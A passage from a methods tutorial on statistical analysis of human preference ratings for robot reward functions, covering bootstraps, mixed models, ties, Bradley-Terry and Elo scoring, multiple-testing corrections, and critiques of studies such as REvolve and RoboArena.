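| 80%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60% | 60% to 80% | 0.005 |
| 95%, 90%, 70%, 55%, 40% | 41% to 99% | 0.13 |

Averages over pairs or runs take the raters as given. If the same 12 people judge everything and happen to share a taste for long strides, the averages all lean the same way and the t-test doesn't notice. A two-way bootstrap allows for this:

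1. Draw ten pairs of clips at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 12 raters from the 12 in the same way.
3. Compute the win rate from the judgements of the drawn raters on the drawn pairs, counting a judgement as often as its rater and its pair came up.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

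If several pairs of clips come from the same training runs, the bootstrap should resample runs instead of pairs. The humanoid study pairs its clips afresh for every starting state, so each run is compared with several others and the pairs don't fall into separate groups. Its bootstrap should therefore resample the five runs trained on the learned reward separately from the five trained on the baseline. It would be simpler to pair each learned-reward run with one baseline run in advance, so that the comparisons form five separate clusters.

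The bootstrap works poorly with few runs because it treats the sample as if it were the whole population. Five runs include few extreme cases, so resampling them understates how much new runs could differ. If the run averages are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval from resampling runs covers the true value only about 85% of the time with five runs and about 90% with ten. Researchers who use the bootstrap because they have too few runs for a t-test therefore get a narrower interval than the t-test would give, but only because the bootstrap underestimates the variation between runs.

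A mixed-effects logistic model handles runs, clips and raters together, and copes with missing answers and unequal numbers. It describes the probability $P$ that a given rater prefers the learned reward's clip in a given pair as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta + a_{\text{run}} + b_{\text{clip}} + c_{\text{rater}},$$

where the last three terms are random deviations whose variances the software estimates. No preference corresponds to $\beta = 0$. The model can also take in the side on which a clip appeared or the starting state.

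With few runs, the estimated between-run variance is often zero even when the true variance is not. The model then ignores the correlation between judgements from the same run, and the p-value becomes far too small. The standard tests of $\beta$ also assume many clusters. With one run per reward, the model can't estimate the between-run variance at all. If researchers leave out the run term, software will still produce a p-value, but it has the same flaw as one computed by treating the 120 votes as independent.

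Readers can also misinterpret $\beta$ when it is converted back to a percentage, which gives the win rate for a typical pair of clips judged by a typical rater, not the average over all pairs. If $\beta$ is 0.63 and the log-odds vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 2, the typical pair has a win rate of 65%, but the average is 60%, because a pair's win rate stays between 0 and 100% however extreme its log-odds are. A study should report the average if that is what it set out to estimate.

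A t-test on per-run averages is the best main analysis for a comparison with five or ten runs per reward. It is easy to check, and it fails visibly when there are too few runs. The mixed model is more useful as a second analysis, or as the main one in a study with dozens of runs.

### Counting ties

Suppose that of 100 independent raters, 40 prefer the learned reward, 25 prefer the baseline and 35 answer "about equal".

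Dropping the ties leaves 40 wins out of 65, a win rate of 62% among people who have a preference, with an exact p-value of about 0.08. Counting each tie as half a vote gives $40 + 17.5 = 57.5$ out of 100, the win rate expected from a forced choice if the undecided had guessed at random.

The choice between dropping ties and counting each as half a vote affects the estimate more than the test. Ties favour neither side, so they don't change the gap of 15 votes or its random variation. A correct test of the half-vote score therefore gives essentially the same p-value as a test without the ties. Entering 57.5 out of 100 into the usual formula for coin tosses is a mistake, because the formula treats the 35 ties as random votes for one side or the other. This overstates the variation and gives a p-value of 0.13.

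Dropping ties can also exaggerate a trivial difference. If 94 raters see no difference and the other six all prefer the learned reward, the win rate without ties is 100% and the p-value is 0.03. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 53%. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties avoids this problem.

### Ratings and the signed-rank test

When raters score each clip on a scale, the analysis starts from differences between scores. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write rewards at two levels, one for choosing the next subtask and one for carrying it out. They compared these hierarchical rewards with "flat" ones that treat the task as a whole. The robots also had to follow instructions about how to do the task, such as delivering all supplies of one type before starting on the other in a simulated rescue.

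They recruited 40 people online and kept 30, with 15 in the rescue task and 15 in a kitchen task. They excluded anyone who failed a question about the instructions. If someone failed a question about what happened in a video, they dropped only that person's ratings of that video. Participants watched three videos per method in the rescue task and two in the kitchen task. For each video, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot had followed the instructions. Each person saw only videos of policies trained with the same random seed.

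Before testing anything, Qian and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings for each method. Each person thus contributes one pair of numbers, however many videos they watched, which removes the clustering by rater. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Subtract each participant's average for one method from their average for the other.
2. Drop the zeros and rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs.
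3. Add up the ranks of the negative differences.
4. Work out how often random signs would give a sum at least as extreme.

In an invented example, eight participants have differences of +0.33, −0.67, +1.00, +1.33, +1.67, +2.00, +2.33 and +2.67. The only negative difference has rank 2. Of the 256 possible combinations of signs, three give negative ranks that sum to 2 or less (no negatives, only rank 1, or only rank 2). The two-sided p-value for the signed-rank test is therefore $2 \times 3/256 = 0.023$. A sign test, which counts seven positives out of eight, gives 0.070. The signed-rank test gives a smaller p-value here because it takes into account that the one participant with a negative difference had only a mild preference.

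In the rescue task, the hierarchical rewards averaged 4.76 for keeping to one type of supply, compared with 2.42 for the other method. The overall averages were 4.64 and 3.46. Both differences were significant. The two methods did about equally well on a safety instruction. In the kitchen task, where the robot had to chop ingredients in a fixed order, the hierarchical rewards averaged 4.47 and the other method averaged 1.70.

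These gaps are large, but the test accounts only for variation among participants. People who saw the same seed judged overlapping sets of policies, so one unusually good policy could raise many participants' averages. In the published results for the rescue task, about 77% of the hierarchical policies got a perfect score from every rater for keeping to one type of supply, compared with 12.5% of the flat ones. These percentages fit 10 of 13 policies and 1 of 8. If those are the counts, Fisher's exact test, applied to policies instead of people, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The policies are not fully independent, since some may share the same lower-level reward. Even so, the finding doesn't seem to depend on one or two unusually good policies.

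Raters saw only policies that completed the task. In the kitchen, sometimes just two of eight flat candidates did. Qian and colleagues' method discards failed policies anyway, so excluding them from the ratings suits their claim. The ratings probably understate how much better the hierarchical rewards are in practice. Someone who trains on a single reward and has to use the resulting policy would need ratings that include the failures.

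### Single Likert items

A Likert item is a statement that people rate from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers disagree about how to analyse responses to a single item. Tung and colleagues asked 25 participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how easy it was to choose between the motions that each method showed them. They reported medians (6 for CRED, 5 and 4.5 for the other two methods) and used the signed-rank test because they considered such ratings ordinal, meaning that we know their order but not the distances between them.

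The strict view is that one shouldn't average ordinal answers at all, because the distances assumed between answers can determine which mean is higher. Suppose that one robot receives a 2 from half its raters and a 5 from the other half, and another robot receives a 3 from everybody. The first has the higher mean, 3.5 to 3. But raters may feel that the step from 2 ("bad") to 3 ("acceptable") is much larger than the steps above it. If the answers 2, 3 and 5 stand for 1, 4 and 5, the means are 3 and 4, and the second robot has the higher mean.

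Defenders of the t-test reply that treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers rarely changes a conclusion. With a few dozen people and a five- or seven-point scale, the t-test's false positive rate stays close to 5%, and it usually agrees with the signed-rank test. Unlike the sign test, which uses only which rating in each pair is higher, the signed-rank test ranks the sizes of the differences, so it too assumes that a change from 1 to 3 is larger than a change from 4 to 5.

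The pragmatic side seems right about testing whether there is a difference, and the strict side has a point about measuring its size. Any of these tests can support the claim that people rated the learned reward's robot higher, but the claim that it was 1.2 points better depends on the spacing between rating points. Publishing how many people gave each answer lets readers judge for themselves.

A more practical problem with a single item is noise. If the reliability of one item (the share of its variance that isn't random error) is $r$, the average of $k$ similar items has a reliability of

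$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If the items have an average correlation of $r = 0.5$, the average of four items has a reliability of 0.8. This only works if the items measure the same thing. "The robot moved smoothly" and "the robot moved without jerking" can be averaged together, but "the robot was fast" measures something else. Li and colleagues instead asked for one rating that covered both whether the robot had done the task and how well it had moved. This saves time, but a graceful robot that did half the task can get the same 3 as a clumsy one that did all of it.

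### Comparing label agreement on the same clips

McNemar's test is the usual paired test for a label-agreement study. Suppose people have judged 300 pairs of clips, and we check which of their judgments each reward function reproduces.

| | Baseline agrees | Baseline disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward agrees | 200 | 40 |
| Learned reward disagrees | 22 | 38 |

The learned reward agrees with 240 of the 300 answers (80%) and the baseline with 222 (74%). Both functions are scored on the same pairs, so a test for two separate samples, which gives a p-value of 0.08, is inappropriate. On 238 pairs, both functions are right or both are wrong, so these pairs don't help to tell which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 62, of which the learned reward gets 40 right and the baseline 22. If the functions were equally good, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either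 one. The exact p-value is therefore the probability that 62 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 22, which is about 0.03.

The interval narrows in the same way. With $b = 40$, $c = 22$ and $n = 300$, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

or 6 points plus or minus 5.1. Treating the samples as separate would give plus or minus 6.7, which includes zero.

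McNemar's test assumes that the 300 pairs are independent, which is false if many of them come from a few recordings. Suppose that 12 of the 40 pairs that only the learned reward got right come from one recording, where a shadow caused the baseline's errors. Without those 12 pairs, the split is 28 to 22 and the p-value is about 0.48. Researchers whose pairs share recordings should compute the difference for each recording and analyse those differences, as with training runs.

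The same test works for two policies that each make one attempt from every starting state, with success in place of agreement.

### No significant difference is not equality

The ten pairs of clips gave a win rate of 60% with a p-value of 0.37. This is only weak evidence that the two rewards are equally good, since the confidence interval, from 36% to 84%, includes win rates at which either reward would be much better than the other.

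Kress-Gazit and colleagues report two energy-bar policies that succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20. They write that neither can be said to outperform the other, but are careful not to call them equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points in favour of the first to 34 in favour of the second.

To show that two rewards are about equally good, researchers have to turn the test around. They first choose a margin, the largest departure from 50% that would make no practical difference. It should match the smallest win rate worth detecting from the planning stage, and they have to fix it before seeing the data, because almost any result is "equivalent" within a wide enough margin. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of five points, one test has to reject a win rate of 45% or less and the other a win rate of 55% or more. In practice, this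 amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on its own side.)

Equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of independent judgements needed for 80% power is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times 0.5}{\text{margin}}\right)^2,$$

which is about 860 for a margin of five points and 215 for ten. An engineer who only wants to know that the learned reward is no worse than a handwritten one can drop the upper test. This is called a non-inferiority test, and with a margin of five points it takes about 620 judgements.

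Two reward functions can differ by a statistically significant amount and still be practically equivalent. With 10,000 independent judgements and a win rate of 51.5%, the p-value is 0.003, but the 90% interval runs from 50.7% to 52.3%. People prefer the learned reward, though by too little to matter for most purposes.

Ignoring clustering is an even bigger problem in an equivalence test than in an ordinary test. It makes the interval too narrow, and a narrower interval is more likely to fit within the equivalence margin. Two rewards that were each trained once could pass easily if the two runs happened to give similar results.

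Li and colleagues describe RoboForge and its baseline as "comparable" on the walking task for one robot, a small gorilla. The averages were 3.79 and 3.71, from 14 ratings each. The same people rated both videos, but without their individual answers we have to treat the ratings as separate samples. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +0.45 points, so the two policies count as equivalent if the margin is half a point. But RoboForge beat the baseline by only 0.37 points overall, and Li and colleagues present that difference as an improvement. To be consistent with that claim, the margin would have to be smaller than 0.37. The interval extends beyond that, so 14 ratings per policy can't establish that the two are comparable.

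## Comparing several reward functions

Most studies of a learned reward compare it with several others, such as a handwritten reward, two earlier methods, and a version of the new method with some part removed. Including the learned reward, that makes five rewards and ten pairs. Ten win rates are hard to take in, so researchers usually condense them into one score per reward.

### The Bradley-Terry model

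The Bradley-Terry model gives each reward $i$ a positive strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

A reward with twice the strength of another wins two thirds of the judgements between them. Only ratios of strengths matter, so researchers often report $400\log_{10}\theta_i$ plus a constant. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

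Suppose that raters judge each pair of three rewards 20 times.

| Pair | Votes | Votes expected by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 to 8 | 12.2 to 7.8 |
| B and C | 14 to 6 | 14.2 to 5.8 |
| A and C | 16 to 4 | 15.8 to 4.2 |

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. To find them, a computer starts with every strength at 1 and repeatedly replaces each one with

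$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\displaystyle\sum_{j} \frac{n_{ij}}{\theta_i + \theta_j}},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of judgements that $i$ won and $n_{ij}$ the number between $i$ and $j$. Reward A won 28, so its first new value is $28/(20/2 + 20/2) = 1.4$. The strengths settle at a ratio of 3.79 to 2.43 to 1, which puts A 77 points above B and B 154 points above C.

The fit also uses indirect evidence, since votes between A and C and between C and B help estimate the difference between A and B. If $M$ rewards are fairly close in strength and each pair has $m$ independent judgements, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about $491/\sqrt{mM}$ points. With five rewards, this is as precise as using $2.5m$ direct judgements of the pair alone.

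### Elo ratings in REvolve

Elo ratings use the same model but update the scores after each judgement. If A and B have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, A's expected result is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}},$$

and A's new rating is $\sigma_A + K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

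Hazra and colleagues used this system in REvolve, with $K = 32$ and a starting rating of 1500. GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards in each of seven generations. In each generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs of videos each, and the ratings influenced which rewards survived and which GPT-4 revised or combined. Comparisons suit this purpose because raters who scored single videos would have to keep adjusting their standards as the policies improved. Noisy ratings do limited harm during a search, since discarding a good reward only makes the search less efficient.

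For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators to rate the best policy from each method. These are the ratings for the humanoid task. The "Auto" versions used training statistics and a handwritten fitness function instead of people.

| Method | Elo score | REvolve's implied win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 1586 | |
| Eureka, with human feedback | 1557 | 54% |
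| REvolve Auto | 1514 | 60% |
| Eureka Auto | 1434 | 71% |
| Expert's reward | 1407 | 74% |

REvolve's expected result against Eureka was 0.542. If one more evaluator prefers Eureka's humanoid to REvolve's, REvolve loses $32 \times 0.542 = 17.3$ points and falls to 1568.7. Eureka rises to 1574.3, so this one vote swaps first and second place.

Elo scores also depend on the order of the judgements. Suppose reward functions A and B both start at 1500 and each wins ten judgements against the other. If A's wins all come first, B finishes 130 points ahead, which implies that B would win 68% of the time. Reversing the order puts A ahead by the same margin. A Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores in both cases, because its likelihood depends only on how often each reward function beat each of the others.

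Collecting more judgements doesn't remove this problem, because each new judgement gets the same weight however many came before it. With $K = 32$, the difference between the ratings of two equally good policies has a standard deviation of about 75 points in the long run. Recent results should count for more in chess because players improve and decline, but a trained policy doesn't change between judgements, so there is little reason to use sequential Elo once all the judgements have been collected.

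### How much a lead of 29 points means

Detecting that one method beats another 54% of the time, with 80% power, takes about 1,130 independent judgements of that pair. When five methods are compared, indirect evidence from the other pairs reduces this to about 450 per pair, but all ten pairs still require about 4,500 judgements in total.

Hazra and colleagues give no intervals for the Elo scores, and they don't state the number of judgements in the final comparison in either their results section or their appendix on Elo scoring. If the final comparison used as many judgements as one generation of the search, it had 200, or 20 per pair. A Bradley-Terry fit to that many independent judgements would estimate the difference as 29 points, plus or minus about 96. On the simulated hand task, REvolve Auto ranks second, two points ahead of Eureka, which implies a win rate of 50.3% against Eureka.

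Even these margins don't include variation between training runs. Hazra and colleagues used two random seeds because training took a lot of compute (about 50 hours on 16 GPUs for one generation of driving policies), and the table contains one selected policy per method. The ranking is therefore better evidence about those policies than about the methods that produced them.

REvolve's lead of 179 points over the expert's reward is more likely to be real. But REvolve could choose the best policy from 112 rewards, while the expert's humanoid reward was a single function that came with the simulation software. The comparison with Eureka is fairer in this respect because both methods generated the same number of candidates.

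### Intervals for scores and ranks

The two-way bootstrap also works for a whole ranking. For each resample of raters and training runs, the researchers fit a new Bradley-Terry model and record each reward's rank and the difference between every pair of scores. They then report the range containing the middle 95% of values for each difference, and how often each reward held each rank. If each method has only one finished policy, they can resample clips instead of runs. In the example with 200 judgements, Eureka would rank above REvolve in about 28% of resamples even if every judgement were independent.

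Reporting intervals for differences between scores is better than reporting them for single scores, because a score has meaning only relative to the others. Readers also tend to treat overlapping intervals as a sign that two rewards are equal. If two scores are independent and equally precise, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the p-value for the difference is below about 0.006, so readers who rely on overlap miss many real differences.

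Jangir and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the crowdworkers' votes in RobotArena ∞, excluding ties, and calculated intervals with a sandwich estimator. This method estimates uncertainty from how far the votes depart from the fitted model and does not require the model to be exactly right. It accounts for clustering only if the researchers first group the votes by rater, clip or run.

### Missing pairs and circular preferences

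A Bradley-Terry fit can estimate a win rate for two reward functions that raters never compared. If A beat B by 12 votes to 8 and B beat C by 14 to 6, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Multiplying them gives odds of 3.5 for A against C, or a win rate of 78%. With only these 40 votes, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 93%.

This works only if a chain of comparisons connects the two rewards. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, no analysis can rank the first pair against the second. Hazra and colleagues had this problem because ratings from REvolve's search had no fixed relation to those from Eureka's, so they needed the final comparison to pool the policies. A similar problem arises when one reward wins every judgement, because its fitted strength grows without limit. Adding half a win and half a loss to each pair that raters compared keeps the strengths finite, but researchers should report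 doing so.

A more awkward case is a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose that each wins by 14 votes to 6. The model gives all three rewards the same score and predicts a win rate of 50% for every pair, although people have clear preferences in each. Comparing the observed votes with the 10 to 10 that the model expects gives

$$\chi^2 = 6 \times \frac{(14-10)^2}{10} = 9.6.$$

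There are three pairs and two free scores, which leaves one degree of freedom and a p-value of about 0.002. The model clearly doesn't fit, and the study should publish the table of pairwise win rates in place of a ranking. (With five rewards and all ten pairs, the same test has six degrees of freedom.)

Majority preferences can form a circle even if every rater is consistent. One third of raters might rank the humanoids A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of all raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Researchers who can identify the groups would see this by analyzing each group's results separately.

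### Testing ten pairs at once

If researchers test all ten pairs of five equally good reward functions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ if the tests are independent. Tests of differences between Bradley-Terry scores are not independent, because each score appears in four of them. In a balanced study, this lowers the chance to about 29%, which is still far too high. REvolve's three Elo tables contain 35 pairs in total.

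The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. Suppose researchers compare a learned reward with four rivals and get p-values of 0.003, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.210. Bonferroni tests each p-value against 0.0125 and rejects only the first null hypothesis. Holm also rejects the second, because it tests the second-smallest p-value against 0.0167.

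| p-value, smallest first | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.014 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.210 | | Not significant |

Bonferroni would use 0.0125 throughout and find only one significant difference. Without any correction, there would be three.

Holm's thresholds can rise without pushing the chance of a false rejection above 5%. Suppose two of the four rivals are really as good as the learned reward. Before Holm's procedure first rejects a true hypothesis, it can have rejected at most the two false ones, so its threshold is no higher than $0.05/2$. The chance that either of the two true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most $2 \times 0.025 = 5\%$. The same argument works for any number of true hypotheses, and the tests don't have to be independent.

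The correction should cover every test that could have supported the claim. If researchers compare ten pairs of reward functions on naturalness, safety and speed, they have run 30 tests, even if they report only the significant ones.

### Choosing one primary comparison in advance

Researchers can avoid most of this increase in sample size by choosing one primary comparison before they collect data, such as the learned reward against the strongest baseline on naturalness, and testing it at the full 5% level. Detecting a win rate of 65% then takes 85 independent judgements, compared with 145 if the comparison is tested as one of ten pairs with a Bonferroni correction. The other comparisons are still useful, but researchers should report them as secondary and apply a separate multiple-comparison correction to them.

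Another option is to rank the comparisons by importance in advance. Researchers test each in order at the 5% level and stop at the first nonsignificant result. No further correction is necessary, because a false positive requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the list. The drawback is that a close comparison near the top can prevent all later ones from being tested.

A primary comparison protects against false positives only if the researchers can't change it later. If the learned reward loses on naturalness but wins on safety, they can easily decide that safety was the main question. Preregistration makes such a change visible. Before collecting judgements for the final analysis, the researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry. It should state the primary comparison, the exact question, the number of runs, clips and raters, the exclusion rules, the treatment of ties,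 the test and the stopping rule. Pilot data can inform the plan but should not enter the final analysis.

If a plan turns out to be wrong, for example because the videos fail to load for a third of raters, the researchers should fix the problem and report the change. They can also explore the data, as long as they make clear to readers which analyses they had planned.

### RoboArena's distributed comparisons

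*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven robot policies from 612 paired comparisons at seven universities. The evaluators used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator their network addresses but not their names. The evaluator ran both policies from closely matched starting conditions, then scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, chose a favourite and explained the choice.

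The random assignment and hidden names make it hard for a laboratory to favour its own policy, unless an evaluator recognises the policy from the robot's movements.

A plain Bradley-Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. On a very easy or very hard task, two policies of different ability may look equally good. Atreya and colleagues therefore assumed a number of hidden task types and modelled a preference for A as

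$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, s(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - s(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr],$$

with $s(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Here $\theta$ is a policy's ability on a logarithmic scale, $\nu_t$ the share of tasks of type $t$, $\tau_t$ their difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ A's particular aptitude for them. Each term is roughly the chance that A copes with the task and B does not. The software estimates all of these quantities from the preferences alone, which is a lot to ask of 612 votes.

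To check the method, Atreya and colleagues ran every policy on every task and used the results as a reference ranking. Their distributed rankings matched this reference more closely than conventional evaluations that used a fixed set of tasks and the same number of robot runs. This is good evidence for testing on varied tasks. However, the study ranks finished policies. A similar study of reward functions would need several policies trained with each reward function.

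Abuelsamen criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The omission matters because 612 comparisons spread evenly over 21 pairs give only 29 per pair. If the comparisons were independent, two policies would have to differ by about 67 points (a 60% win rate) for the difference to be significant, before correcting for multiple testing. Policies ranked next to each other may well differ by less.

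### Rankings that allow early stopping

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reanalysed RoboArena's data in *AnyRank* and showed that a ranking without intervals can hide how uncertain the order is. After 2,450 robot runs, the leaderboard's version of the Bradley-Terry model placed the policy PG-FSQ second and PG-Diff third. After 5,106 runs, the two had swapped places, and so had the policies in fourth and fifth. In a larger ranking of 15 policies, one with only eight comparisons came fourth. Its score was 0.43 ± 0.74, a range that includes the scores of every policy from second place to fourteenth.

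AnyRank gives a partial ranking and leaves close policies undecided. The evaluator first sets a limit, such as 10%, on the probability that the ranking contains any wrong ordering. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the 10% among the pairs. With three policies, each pair gets 3.3%.
2. After every robot run, update the evidence for each pair with N-SCORE, the betting test that remains valid however often one looks.
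3. When the evidence settles a pair, pass its share of the risk to the undecided pairs. Their thresholds rise to 5%, and the last pair's to 10%, as in Holm's correction.
4. Choose the next policy to run at random, favouring those that hold up a pair with a large share of the risk.
5. Stop at any time and report the pairs that are settled. If A is better than B and B better than C, A is also better than C, at no extra risk.

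The evaluator may give more of the initial risk to pairs that look easy in a simulator. A poor simulator makes the method slower but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as the evaluator fixes the shares before the first run.

After 5,106 runs, AnyRank ranked five policies above $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$ above PG-Bin, but did not order the top five. This is less satisfying than a full ranking from one to seven, but it avoids claiming an order among the top five that later data could contradict.

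AnyRank needed about half as many runs as a sequential Bonferroni method to fully rank four of the RoboArena policies. In simulations, it needed 37% fewer runs for ten policies with up to 5,000 runs each, but only 6% fewer for five policies with up to 500 each. Both methods still need many runs to separate policies that perform similarly.

Badithela and colleagues are less convincing when they treat disagreement with AnyRank as proof of error. For the four-policy subset, the Bradley-Terry model ranked PG-Diff first after 1,200 runs, whereas AnyRank ranked $\pi_0$-FAST first using all the data. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry ranking has a 90% chance of being wrong. But AnyRank's guarantee limits how often it makes mistakes over many studies, not the probability that a particular ranking is wrong.

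The two methods can also disagree because AnyRank compares average progress scores and the Bradley-Terry model compares preferences. In an example from Badithela and colleagues, one policy scores 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The steady policy has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70, but the erratic one wins 70% of direct comparisons. Badithela and colleagues count it as a mistake to rank the erratic policy first, which it is if the goal is average progress. If researchers want to know which attempt people will prefer, that ranking is correct. For a quality such as a natural gait, there may be no progress score to average.

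Researchers could still use AnyRank to compare reward functions if, as with N-SCORE, they count each new training run, judged by new raters, as one trial. The trial's result would be the run's average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and AnyRank would help decide which reward function to use in the next run. The published results assume that no two policies have exactly the same average, but evaluators can allow for exact ties by halving the risk limit.

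### What to report

Abuelsamen proposes that robot evaluations publish raw counts, the exact wording of the success criterion, and the type of interval. A study with human raters needs to report more than these three items.

| Part of the study | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Claim | The estimand, the primary comparison, the registered plan and any departures from it |
| Training | The learning algorithm and settings, the number of runs per reward, and how many candidates each method had |
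| Selection | Who or what chose the rewards, saved policies and clips, and by which rule |
| Clips | Starting states, length, camera view, and the number removed for each method |
| Raters | How the researchers recruited them, how many they excluded and why, and whether any had helped to train a reward |
| Procedure | The exact question and answer options, the blinding, and the order and sides of the clips |
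| Judgements | Wins, losses and ties for every pair, with the number of raters, clips and runs behind them |
| Analysis | The model, the treatment of ties and clustering, and intervals for the differences |
| Testing | Every comparison made, the correction for multiple tests, and the stopping rule |

Researchers should also publish the individual judgements, with anonymous codes for the rater, clip and training run. A reader who had the votes behind the REvolve humanoid table could fit a Bradley-Terry model and estimate how uncertain the 29-point lead is.
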